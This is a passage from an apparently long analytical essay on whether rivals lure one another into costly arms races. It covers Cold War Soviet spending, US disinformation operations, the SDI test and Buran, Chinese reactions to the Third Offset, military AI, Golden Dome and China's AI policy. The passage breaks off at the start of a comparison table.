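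Their best evidence concerns leaders who did not share Gorbachev's ideas. Leonid Brezhnev lectured his commanders about controlling expenses in 1982, when spending was already growing slowly. Gorbachev's conservative rivals wanted to reduce the cost of the Soviet Union's position abroad even more than he did. Gorbachev himself first planned to raise military spending, and turned to large unilateral cuts only in 1988, when the deficit was growing quickly.

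But economic decline does not fully explain when Soviet policy changed. In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Trachtenberg (2014) argues that Soviet leaders had known about the decline since the late 1960s, and suggests that they had begun to retreat long before Gorbachev. In December 1981 Andropov told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would not send troops to Poland, even if the opposition movement Solidarity took control. The historian Mark Kramer, however, doubts that any of Gorbachev's predecessors would have considered his liberalising steps. Decline probably made some retreat likely, but Gorbachev's choices strongly influenced how far it went and how badly the economy suffered during it.

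### A standing burden and a provoked increase

The United States contributed to the Soviet defence burden. Without a rich and well-armed rival, the Soviet Union probably would not have spent 15 percent of its output on defence for so long. But it had built up most of this burden before 1975, and it might have bought many of the same forces anyway to control Eastern Europe or guard its border with China.

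In a ruinous race, Soviet military spending would have grown much faster than it did in the 1980s. If it had started at 15 percent of output and grown by 8 percent a year, the American rate, while the economy grew by 2 percent, defence would have taken about 20 percent of output after five years. The Soviet Union did not attempt such a buildup in the first half of the decade, and it abandoned a milder increase after three years.

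It is less clear whether the slowdown was a refusal to race. Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, suggested that Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s may have thought the threat was manageable and that they were already producing weapons fast enough, which would make the slowdown a choice. But given the shortages of materials and energy, their factories might have struggled to produce much more anyway. Either way, the slowdown began six years before Reagan became president, so suspicion of him cannot have caused it.

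## Deception meant to misdirect a rival's research

A government that invents a scientific breakthrough and passes the news to a rival's spies must want the rival to act on it. Intent is harder to prove with American bombers, because the United States bought them to fight wars, whether or not anyone also meant them to make the Soviet Union overspend. American agencies fed the Soviet Union false reports about weapons research more than once during the Cold War, but the reports' effect on Soviet research is much less certain.

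### Operation Shocker

In 1959 the FBI arranged for Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant, to meet a Soviet naval attaché, who took him for a willing spy. Cassidy worked as a double agent for the next two decades. According to Penguin Random House's summary of *Cassidy's Run* (2000), the journalist David Wise's book about him, the operation was code-named Shocker, ran for 23 years and drew in ten Soviet spies, including a professor at the University of Minnesota.

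The FBI and the army used Cassidy both to expose spies and to pass false reports of an American breakthrough in nerve agents. According to an account reprinted in Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*, they wanted Moscow to believe that the United States had a large chemical weapons programme, and they wanted Soviet weapons chemists to waste their time on a dead end.

This was a cheap way to impose costs on the Soviets, who even paid for the material. According to the book's jacket text, reproduced on Biblio's page for *Cassidy's Run*, Moscow paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for more than 4,500 pages of classified documents. Many of the pages were presumably genuine, since a spy who delivers only falsehoods soon loses credibility. The main drawback of the deception was therefore that it also gave away real secrets.

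The plan had a serious flaw. Soviet chemists would spend years on a dead end only if their superiors believed the Americans had found something valuable there. But a government that believes its rival has a much deadlier weapon may expand all its research on such weapons, including the lines that work. The Americans also could not be sure that Soviet chemists would fail where their own had, or that they would find nothing else along the way.

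Whether the deception had this effect is uncertain. The publisher's summary says only that it "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. According to Ramsay, the historian Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, told a conference at Princeton that it "may have spurred" the Soviets to produce more lethal agents. Others were less cautious. The Daily Telegraph, in a headline that Ramsay cites, said an American blunder had triggered a "global germ bomb race".

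The Soviet Union did develop new nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, including the group known as Novichok. But it already had a large chemical weapons programme, and the United States really was working on nerve agents, so Moscow had good reason to continue even without Cassidy's material. A Soviet document linking a decision to that material would show that it influenced the programme, but none seems to have been found.

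### The biological weapons disinformation

The timing is more suggestive in a related deception about biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced these weapons in November 1969 and ended the American offensive programme. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. Meanwhile, Soviet intelligence was receiving reports that the American programme had continued in secret.

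One source of these reports was Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who secretly worked for the FBI and the CIA. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) described how Polyakov and others passed the false story to Moscow, and asked in the subtitle whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". The Soviet leadership intensified its own biological weapons work in January 1973, at about the time the story arrived.

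Soviet leaders had other reasons to expand the programme. The Soviet Union had studied biological weapons since the 1920s, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, was pressing them to put the latest biology to military use. They may also have already distrusted Nixon. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the programme and moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement, though the disinformation may have contributed to their disbelief.

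The Soviet Union went on to build an enormous biological weapons programme in breach of the treaty. If the deception contributed to that at all, it did the United States far more harm than good. A Soviet official who believed that the Americans were cheating had a reason to cheat as well, and a strong argument against any colleague who wanted to comply. American intelligence would then have undermined a treaty that American diplomats had just negotiated, and it could not have corrected the story without endangering its agents.

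The years of Soviet spending that this deception would have helped to bring about produced weapons that the United States had given up and could not easily defend against. This is an extreme case of Schelling's warning that imposing a cost on an enemy may also bring a loss to oneself. The cost-exchange ratio leaves out that loss, so it would make the deception look like a triumph, since a few false reports would have contributed to so much spending. A government that uses a weapon as bait has to persuade its rival that the weapon is worth having, and the rival may succeed in building it.

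### The missile-defence test

In August 1993, the New York Times, citing four unnamed former Reagan administration officials, reported that the Pentagon had used deception to make the Soviet Union overspend on missile defence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, the officials alleged that the Pentagon had rigged a crucial 1984 test and faked other data to feed the Soviets "half-truths and lies" about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). They claimed that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had approved the deception, and that it had helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars on countering SDI. They said the false information had also reached Congress, where it helped to win more money for the programme.

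The test was the last of four in the army's Homing Overlay Experiment. In each, the army launched a target from California and an interceptor from Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. The interceptor had to find the target with an infrared sensor, which detects heat, and collide with it. The first three interceptors missed, but the fourth hit its target in June 1984.

The newspaper's sources said the target had carried a beacon that guided the interceptor towards it. Former officials denied this in The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*. Frank Gaffney, formerly of Reagan's Defense Department, said the interceptor had no receiver for such a signal. Weinberger said there had been no reason to deceive Moscow, which already knew what the Americans were doing.

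Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirms that the Defense Department planned to deceive the Soviet Union by making near misses look like hits. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect them, presumably because the interceptors did not come close enough to the target. The department dropped the plan before the third test. Some of the deception equipment was still on the target in the fourth test, but GAO concluded that the interceptor found the target with its own sensor and destroyed it by collision.

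GAO also found that the department had made the target more visible to the infrared sensor. The auditors considered this reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would work, but the department had not told Congress about it or about the deception plan. If an interceptor had narrowly missed in one of the first two tests, the false success would probably have misled Congress, which approved the department's budget, as well as Moscow.

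The findings also weaken the claim that the deception was meant to make the Soviet Union overspend. The first test took place in February 1983, a month before Reagan announced SDI, and the Defense Department had abandoned the plan by the third test that December, before SDI formally began. GAO says the aim was to influence Soviet perceptions of American missile defences and the arms-control talks. Such a bluff could improve the American bargaining position even if the Soviet Union spent nothing in response.

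The claim that the deception was meant to make the Soviets overspend comes from former officials who spoke after the Soviet collapse, when they could say the deception had contributed to victory. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's Strategic Deception Initiative*, a hostile opinion piece, reports their defence that most countries use deception to make adversaries divert scarce resources. Overspending of tens of billions of dollars is also hard to reconcile with Podvig's finding that the Soviet response to SDI consisted mostly of projects already under way.

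Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, reportedly called SDI "the greatest sting operation in history". Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, recalls in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he replied, "There was no sting, there was no plan." But he notes that the CIA fed false technical intelligence to the Soviet military in an operation called Project Farewell. He suggests that this may have produced the exaggerated assessments of American weapons that Gorbachev received before Reykjavik.

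Yonas offers no direct evidence for that link. The Soviet defence industry wanted money for its own projects, so it had reason to exaggerate anyway. Some in the industry hoped SDI would exhaust the Americans. According to Yonas, Oleg Baklanov, who ran the Soviet space industry, wanted the United States to waste money on a shield while the Soviet Union pressed ahead with anti-satellite weapons.

### Buran, a race that nobody set up

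The space shuttle was the American technology that the Soviet Union most conspicuously wasted money copying, but the United States does not seem to have deceived Moscow about it. Nixon approved the shuttle in 1972, and NASA promoted it as a cheaper way to reach orbit. Soviet analysts checked NASA's figures and could not make sense of them.

Yuri Mozzhorin headed TsNIIMash, the leading Soviet space research institute. In an interview quoted in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, he recalled that the Americans had been launching less than 150 tons a year and now planned to launch 1,770 tons a year on 60 shuttle flights. They also planned to bring 820 tons a year back to Earth, although nothing was then coming back. NASA promised to cut costs tenfold, but his institute calculated that there would be no saving. He inferred that the shuttle "clearly had a focused military goal". His staff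 suspected it would carry experimental laser and particle-beam weapons into orbit and bring them back for adjustment.

The institute was right about the costs. The shuttle never made spaceflight cheap, and it flew only 135 times in thirty years. But "the Americans were lying to themselves", as The Space Review put it, and NASA's implausible figures were not a cover story meant to deceive Moscow.

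In a secret 1976 study, the Soviet mathematicians Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze concluded that the American space shuttle was probably a bomber or a spy plane, according to The Space Review's *Target Moscow*. The shuttle itself made up about two-thirds of the mass that reached orbit, so an ordinary rocket of similar size could carry roughly three times the payload. They thought the shuttle was better only at manoeuvring through the atmosphere, which would allow it to return to its Californian base after a single orbit. They also worked out how it could dive towards Moscow, release a nuclear weapon and fly home.

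Soviet analysts did not address the fact that the shuttle's cargo doors were on top and could not open during re-entry. They also relied on a mistranslated American document that called the Pentagon the shuttle's main future user, where the original called it an important one. They knew about the shuttle's scientific uses but dismissed them as "good cover", so evidence of a civilian purpose could not change their minds.

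The Soviet government ordered its space shuttle, Buran, on 17 February 1976, before the head of the mathematicians' institute signed this study on 24 March. Day notes in *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* that the historian Bart Hendrickx had pointed this out in 2007. Many veterans of the Soviet space programme believed that the study led to Buran, but at most it strengthened a commitment that the leadership had already made.

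The decree shows that the leadership also saw a military threat. Its first stated aim was to counter military use of space by the "likely adversary". It required a craft that could carry 30 tons into orbit and bring back 20, roughly the same capacity as the American shuttle. Yet in June 1974 six Soviet institutes, including Mozzhorin's, had concluded that such a system made little economic sense for the Soviet Union. Alexander Bashilov, an engineer who later ran the company that built Buran's airframe, told Smithsonian magazine for *White Elephant* that the country "had no choice but to respond". Cathleen Lewis, a Smithsonian curator, told National Geographic that many Soviet space scientists deplored the decision.

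www1.ru's *Первый полёт «Бурана»* (2025), a Russian article on Buran's first flight, puts the total cost at about 16.5 billion rubles and says that more than 1,200 enterprises took part. Stepan Mikoyan, who directed the flight tests, thought nobody could say exactly what it had cost. If the Soviet Union spent the whole sum in the 13 years up to the first flight, that was about 1.3 billion rubles a year, or a little over 1 percent of the CIA's estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1980. Buran was therefore very expensive for a single project, but it could not have bankrupted the country.

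Buran flew in space only once, on 15 November 1988, when it circled the Earth twice without a crew and landed automatically. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Buran reusable orbiter*, launching about 20 tons on Buran would have cost an estimated 270 million rubles, compared with 5.5 million on the existing Proton rocket. Igor Volk, the lead test pilot, said that no design bureau was developing satellites to fit its cargo bay. He also remembered a drunken superior remarking that an accident on the orbital flight would give them a good reason to cancel the programme. The programme's funding ran out in 1992.

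Soviet officials could have explained the American spending as a hidden weapon, a trap or a mistake, but in the surviving accounts they considered only the weapon. This was partly a reasonable precaution, since overlooking a real weapon could be disastrous, while building an unnecessary shuttle would only waste money. Soviet analysts may also have found it hard to believe that such a capable rival had misjudged its own programme. The industry had little reason to correct them. Valentin Glushko, whose design bureau led the project, reportedly cared about Buran mainly as a heavy payload for his new rocket, Energiya.

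A government that cannot explain a rival's spending will tend to assume a threat. Gorbachev did suspect in 1986 that the Americans wanted to wear his country out with SDI, but his scientists had told him that the shield was unlikely to work. Nobody doubted that the space shuttle would fly, so Soviet officials had less reason to ask whether it was a lure.

The Americans do not seem to have wanted to alarm the Soviets. In February 1978 William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, argued against sending shuttles north from Florida on routes that would cross the Soviet Union. He warned that the launches could resemble a missile attack, and that if a shuttle broke up on the way, Moscow might respond severely.

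The United States also faced a somewhat more capable rival as a result. Energiya could lift about 100 tons, far more than the American shuttle. It worked perfectly on its first flight in May 1987, though its payload, the Skif mock-up, was lost.

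## China's military and the suspicion of an American trap, 2014 to 2026

When the American secretary of defense, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset Strategy in November 2014, some Chinese analysts suspected a trap. Soviet analysts of the American space shuttle, by contrast, seem to have considered only that it might be a weapon. In Pentagon usage, an offset makes up for a rival's larger forces with better technology, as Eisenhower's nuclear weapons did in the 1950s and stealth aircraft and precision weapons did late in the Cold War. Hagel's plan was to regain military superiority over China and Russia, partly through AI, autonomous weapons and machines to help people make decisions in battle.

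### Trap, hoax or strategy?

Chinese researchers published hundreds of papers on the plan. In *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (2017), Fan Gaoyue, a retired senior colonel and former chief specialist at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, sorted their views into three groups. Some analysts called the plan a trap to drag China and Russia into a military competition that favoured the United States. Others called it a hoax to cover American weaknesses. The rest saw a real competitive strategy to strengthen America's technological lead and protect its allies. Any government faces nearly the same possibilities when a rival announces a costly new technology, which may be a lure, a bluff or a threat.

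Fan leaned towards seeing it as a real strategy. Fan thought the United States was anxious about its relative economic decline, a changing world order, a more confident China and a resurgent Russia, and wanted to shift the competition into fields where it had lasting advantages, such as space, undersea warfare and unmanned weapons. Andrew Marshall had recommended a very similar approach against the Soviet Union in 1972. A trap and a strategy are hard to tell apart here, because a rival that follows the United States into those fields competes at a disadvantage whether or not anyone in Washington wants it to overspend.

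Fan doubted that the plan would work as well as its predecessors. America's share of world output had fallen from about 34 percent during the Cold War to about 23 percent, and automatic budget cuts could take nearly $1 trillion from the Pentagon over ten years. China's economy was about two-thirds the size of America's, and Russia's about one-eighth. On those figures, if the United States spent $80 billion on new weapons, China would have to spend more than about $53 billion in reply to bear a heavier burden as a share of output. For Russia, the threshold would be $10 billion. A trap set for both countries would therefore have been much more dangerous for Russia than for China.

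Fan's brief is good evidence that Chinese analysts discussed the idea of a trap, but it does not show how many believed it or whether the idea reached the leadership. Fan wrote in English for a University of California project that the US Army partly funded, and a retired officer might well want to persuade American readers that their plan was futile. *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”* (Wood, 2016), an earlier survey of the same debate, describes Chinese doubts about the plan's cost and about how long any technological lead could last, but mentions nobody who called the plan a trap. One Chinese author complained of "Cold War thinking", and another asked in a title whether the plan was hope or fantasy.

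### The overturned cart

Fan wrote that the American technology drive of the late Cold War had "played a role" in the collapse of the Soviet economy, and that China and Russia would not "follow the track of the overturned cart", a Chinese expression for repeating someone else's disaster.

The political scientist Pei reports a stronger version of this lesson in *China Can't Win an Arms Race With the US*. Chinese leaders are said to have commissioned detailed studies after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the researchers concluded that one of its biggest mistakes was an arms race that bankrupted it. Pei thinks China now faces a dilemma. If it tries to match American military power, it will have to raise defence spending radically and fall into the same trap as the Soviets, but if it does not answer an American build-up, it may become even less secure.

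The history behind this lesson is doubtful, since Soviet military spending did not surge in response to Reagan and the economy collapsed during Gorbachev's reforms. A government can still act on a mistaken lesson, and keeping military spending in line with the economy is sensible advice either way. But Chinese leaders have drawn other lessons from the Soviet collapse. In a December 2012 speech that later leaked, Xi Jinping blamed it on wavering ideals and the Soviet Communist Party's loss of control over the army. A leader who believes this will worry at least as much about his officers' loyalty as about military spending.

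Fan predicted that China would let the Americans compete as they liked and respond in its own way, which echoes a maxim of Mao Zedong's about fighting. China would use asymmetric methods and develop the technologies it needed most, rather than compete tit for tat. Fan expected it to invest in aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare to "narrow the gap" with the American military. All four also appear in Fan's description of the American plan, so China could reject the American race in principle and still spend its money in much the same fields.

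### What the Chinese military did

Fear of falling behind seems to have influenced the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, much more than fear of overspending. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) found that PLA researchers had followed the Third Offset closely and worried about a "technological surprise attack". The PLA had been slow to adopt information technology, and its officers did not want to fall a generation behind again. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the science and technology commission of China's top military body, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

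In July 2017, a few months after Fan's brief appeared, the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan. Its goal was for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. Most of the plan was civilian, but it also called for AI in military command, war-gaming and equipment. That October, Xi told a party congress to speed up military "intelligentization". The PLA uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI is as central as information technology is now.

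In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania concludes that American concepts and programmes had "evidently intensified" China's own military innovation. She also gives much of the credit to the March 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Chinese officers held seminars on the match because they saw the game as similar to commanding in war. As with the Soviet shuttle, a rival's achievement provoked spending although it was not intended as bait.

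Chinese military writing fits this account. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 articles from China's largest academic database, published between 1988 and 2022. Interest was slight until 2015 and then grew quickly. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. The usual conclusion was that China had to catch up. Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, wrote in 2016 that a military which fell behind in AI might never recover, because it might not have time to do so during a war.

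A few writers were more cautious. In 2022 Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". They were worried that the PLA would misunderstand AI on its own, rather than be deceived by the United States.

This sample probably understates suspicion of a trap. The researchers included only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, so they would have missed most papers about the Third Offset as a whole, including many that Fan had in mind. Most of the authors were also officers, defence engineers and academics who worked on military AI and had reason to favour it. One who urged China to catch up worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company that was testing swarms of up to 200 drones by 2018. Soviet weapons designers had similarly used American programmes to win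 money.

The Third Offset cannot explain all of China's military modernisation, because much of it came earlier. Robert Work, who led the Third Offset as deputy secretary of defense, later co-wrote a report for CNAS, a Washington think tank. *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019) argues that China had been pursuing its own offset strategy since the 1990s. American precision weapons had routed Iraq in 1991, and in 1996 China could not track the two American carrier groups sent to the waters around Taiwan. According to the report, China responded by developing long-range missiles and ways to disable American communications, so that the United States would find it too costly to intervene. Work had an interest in presenting his programme as a necessary answer, but the dates support him. Seen this way, the United States was the target of cost imposition, and the Third Offset was its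 response.

The PLA's interest in AI has grown since. At the end of July 2026, Xi told a Politburo meeting that the armed forces should use more unmanned and intelligent technology and "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, 2026). In October, PLA Daily's *Grasping the Timing and Trend of Military Intelligentization* (2026) opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology changes warfare almost by force, often against commanders' will. An officer who takes this literally has no reason to ask whether a rival wants China to adopt the technology, since China will have to adopt it anyway. By November, according to another PLA Daily article, intelligent technology was reaching every part of the armed forces.

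Outsiders cannot say how much this costs. The PLA has published no official guidance on what intelligentized warfare involves, and *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls the PLA's definitions purposefully vague. Purchasing documents give a better idea of what the military wants. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for AI to help with command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. These requests are good evidence of ambition, but they do not show which systems the PLA bought or whether those systems worked.

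Some of the PLA's choices look thrifty. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Lau (2025) found that the PLA was adopting AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. They describe this as part of a push for cheap, Chinese-controlled AI infrastructure. Using a model that a private company has already trained spares the PLA most of the cost of developing one. This would be a sensible way to avoid a ruinous race, but it would be just as sensible for any military with a good domestic supplier.

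American policy has also made the theory of a trap harder to apply to AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with trying to lure it into an AI race. According to CSET's summary of the procurement study, the PLA is still seeking advanced semiconductors designed in the United States. InternetUA's *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of AI in Future Wars* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced chips from the American company Nvidia.

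### Fooling the enemy's AI

The PLA has also looked for cheap ways to make an enemy's AI fail, as Soviet designers planned to do with American missile defences. During a night exercise at Zhurihe, in Inner Mongolia, one side used AI-assisted targeting to destroy what looked like its opponent's artillery, but many of the guns were decoys. The attackers had revealed their positions by firing and lost more than half of their firing units. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes this exercise as an example of what the PLA calls counter-AI warfare.

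PLA writers group the ways to counter an enemy's AI by whether they target its data, algorithms or computing power. To corrupt the data, troops can disguise how a vehicle appears to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and even imitate the vibration of a different engine. They can attack the algorithms with inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses or make it run useless searches. To exhaust the computing power, they can bomb data centres or flood the battlefield with electronic noise that machines must process. Chinese companies already sell some of the equipment, including full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts.

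Decoys can be a very good bargain. If 10 real guns stand among 40 convincing fakes, an enemy who cannot tell them apart will waste four shots out of five. If better AI lets the enemy recognise half of the fakes, 30 targets remain and the enemy still wastes two shots out of three. The defender can then cancel the gain from the enemy's investment in AI by inflating another 40 decoys.

This asymmetric response resembles what Fan recommended, but it adds to the PLA's own AI programmes rather than replacing them. It also gives the PLA a reason to understand AI well, since officers have to learn how models fail before they can exploit the failures. PLA Daily has also warned commanders against depending on their own side's technology, and recommends exercises in which they practise overruling bad advice from AI. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026)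 thinks the newspaper may no longer be able to keep its old promise that commanders will remain in charge.

### AGI in the military's newspaper

On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, published an article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Its co-author Hu Xiaofeng, a former major general who designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system, had warned in 2016 that China might never catch up. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) argues that AGI must be a priority in future operations. It calls AGI "entirely different", partly because AGI would speed up science itself, and so rejects for AGI the view that AI will only improve existing weapons and that enthusiasts may be exaggerating it as they once exaggerated cyberwarfare.

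Most of the article is about the dangers of AGI. Rong and Hu expect AGI to reduce some of the miscalculations that lead to war, but also to create new uncertainty and overconfidence. If AGI favours the attacker, each side may decide that its best defence is to strike first. They doubt that AGI would be a reliable deterrent, because letting a machine decide when to fire is reckless, while leaving the decision to people makes the threat less frightening. They ask whether humans could control something more intelligent than themselves, and conclude that AI must remain under human control. They advise embracing AGI boldly but cautiously, and guarding against a surprise attack by an adversary using it.

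Rong and Hu never suggest that the United States is using AGI as a lure, though they had an obvious opportunity. Two months earlier, a commission that advises the US Congress on China had called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race for AGI, but the article does not mention this proposal. They do warn that governments could easily overestimate an adversary's AGI because nobody has experience with it, which is a good reason to be careful about racing. They also expect cheap AGI-enabled weapons to start a new arms race, but they have in mind small and medium-sized countries buying drones, not an American plan to exhaust China.

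A single article does not establish Chinese policy. PLA Daily's editors check that its contents fit party and military positions, so the ideas were at least acceptable, and Hu was influential. But the article's English translator found no visible follow-up. Later Chinese military writing turned to practical matters, such as how to use DeepSeek and what equipment to buy. In August 2026 InternetUA reported that the head of the PLA's army engineering university wanted algorithms to draw up the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. His case for AI as a tool for commanders did not depend on AGI.

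### Golden Dome

American missile defence has revived the Cold War dispute more directly. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield for the whole United States, later named Golden Dome, with some interceptors in orbit. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be ready by the end of 2029.

Chinese officials objected to the American missile shield at once, and *China's Responses to the U.S. "Golden Dome" Missile Defense Initiative* (Van Oudenaren, 2025) collects their statements. A defence ministry spokesman compared the shield to Pandora's box and accused the United States of provoking an arms race in space. China and Russia declared jointly that it would endanger strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. Like Soviet leaders in 1983, they feared that the shield could support an American first strike.

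One Chinese news site asked whether Golden Dome was a real threat or a "paper tiger". It cited an American Physical Society estimate that stopping ten solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles could take 16,000 interceptors, mainly because, as with SDI, most would be out of range at any moment. It also cited a former Pentagon space official who was far more optimistic. It concluded that Golden Dome would be harmful either way, since a working shield would start a vicious cycle of arms racing and a useless one would still show how reckless the United States was. Its article did not mention the possibility that Washington wanted China to waste money. A Chinese military website did accuse the United States of a financial trick, but on its own allies, saying that a "cash-strapped" Washington would force them to pay for the shield.

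Golden Dome would be a poor way to lure China into overspending in any case, because China can respond by building more missiles, and the United States would have far more trouble keeping up. The American Physical Society estimates that each extra Chinese missile fired in the same attack would require about 1,600 more interceptors. Even at an improbably low $1 million each, those interceptors would cost $1.6 billion, many times the likely cost of the missile.

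China's nuclear build-up began well before Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, so the shield cannot have caused it. Beijing had, however, worried for decades that American missile defences would make its small arsenal useless. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and a little over 600 in 2024, and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 satellite images revealed more than 300 new missile silos in China's northern deserts. China's arsenal is still much smaller than the American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, but tripling it in four years hardly shows restraint. Van Oudenaren notes that Chinese critics of Golden Dome do not acknowledge their own country's build-up, or its reluctance to join arms-control talks with Washington and Moscow.

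Russian leaders have been more explicit about the cost of racing. In his annual address in 2006, President Vladimir Putin warned against the Soviet mistake of paying for defence at the expense of the economy, and promised cheaper, asymmetric answers to American weapons. In February 2019, as the treaty on intermediate-range missiles was collapsing, he said that Russia would not let anyone draw it into a costly arms race and would pay for new missiles from its existing budget. Russia's new weapons include a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik, a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, and Avangard, the gliding warhead that descends from a Soviet answer to SDI. These are probably much cheaper than a missile shield, but Russia keeps the costs secret, and Burevestnik's development has been long and troubled. Putin's promise to avoid a costly arms race did not limit Russia's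 total military spending, which reached about 7 percent of GDP in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

### A much lighter burden than the Soviet one

China has so far avoided a military burden like the Soviet Union's. Fan puts its defence budget at 1.25 to 1.5 percent of GDP, compared with 3.5 percent in the United States. The official figure leaves out some military spending, as the Soviet budget did, but probably much less. The table is based on the fairly pessimistic assumption that the true figure could be twice the official one.

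| | Soviet Union, about 1980 | China, about 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending as a share of output | About 15% | 1.25–1.5% officially, up to 3% if the true figure is double |
| Size of economy compared with America's | 40–57% | About 67% |
| Economic growth per year | About 2% | About 7% |

China increased its military spending very quickly while keeping it low as a share of output. CNAS estimates that the spending rose by at least 620 percent in real terms between 1996 and 2015, or about 11 percent a year. That rate meets Michael Wallace's threshold for an arms race, although American spending grew far more slowly over the period. China could afford the increase because its economy was growing almost as fast. If a defence budget starts at 1 percent of output and grows by 11 percent a year while the economy grows by 9 percent, it takes only 1.4 percent of output after 19 years. If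 the economy grows by 2 percent a year, as the Soviet one did, the same budget takes 5 percent.

This advantage is shrinking as Chinese growth slows. The official defence budget rose by 7.2 percent in 2025. If the budget kept growing by 7 percent a year and the economy by only 4 percent, defence spending would rise from 1.5 to 2 percent of output in ten years. At those rates, it would take about 80 years in total to reach the Soviet level of 15 percent.

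This low burden reflects a policy that began before the Soviet collapse. In the 1980s Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, put economic growth first, told the armed forces to be patient and cut a million troops. The official defence budget fell from about 5 percent of output in 1979, the year of China's war with Vietnam, to about 1.5 percent in 1989. The Soviet collapse in 1991 gave Chinese leaders another argument for the policy.

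## China's AI policy since 2023: refusal to race, lack of chips, or a different aim

China's government treats AI as a national priority, but it has not announced a project to reach AGI before the United States. Its main policy is to spread AI through the economy. Chinese companies build models that trail the best American ones by months. They will roughly double their spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, to about a sixth of what American companies spend. China could be refusing to race, or it could be racing with too few chips.

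### The AI+ plan

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called "AI+". It aims for 70 percent adoption of new AI devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and similar applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, with a further milestone in 2035. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. A more detailed plan for manufacturing followed in January 2026.

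These are targets for using AI, and China could meet them with phone assistants and factory software even if no Chinese laboratory ever overtook OpenAI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were aiming for a general-purpose technology that would speed up many industries, rather than AGI.

Whatever the Chinese state is doing about AGI, it is racing in semiconductors. Chan said China is trying to make nearly every part of the supply chain at home, an effort he compared to the Manhattan Project. Its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past American export controls.

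In July 2025 Xi Jinping, openly worried about waste, asked a conference on urban policy whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. More than 30 provincial governments are backing their own AI companies, according to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026), and officials in Anhui province justified their AI investments by pointing to competition with other regions. Chinese AI companies also undercut one another. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of one model by 99 percent in May 2024, and DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its flagship by 75 percent two years later.

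Xi's warning was about Chinese provinces copying one another, a problem he would have had even if the United States had no AI industry. The warning is therefore poor evidence that he suspects the United States wants China to overspend on AI.

### Money and computing power

The best recent figures come from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study of 13 listed companies. It forecasts that their spending on AI infrastructure will rise by 103 percent in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and reach about $193 billion in 2027. Three of the 13 are state-owned telephone companies, so the state funds part of this spending directly. The state also has a $138 billion national venture fund, though AI is only one of its targets. Rhodium expects further state money to go mainly to chips rather than to the laboratories that train frontier models.

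The table compares the two countries. The investment and revenue figures come from *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026), and the data-centre figures from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
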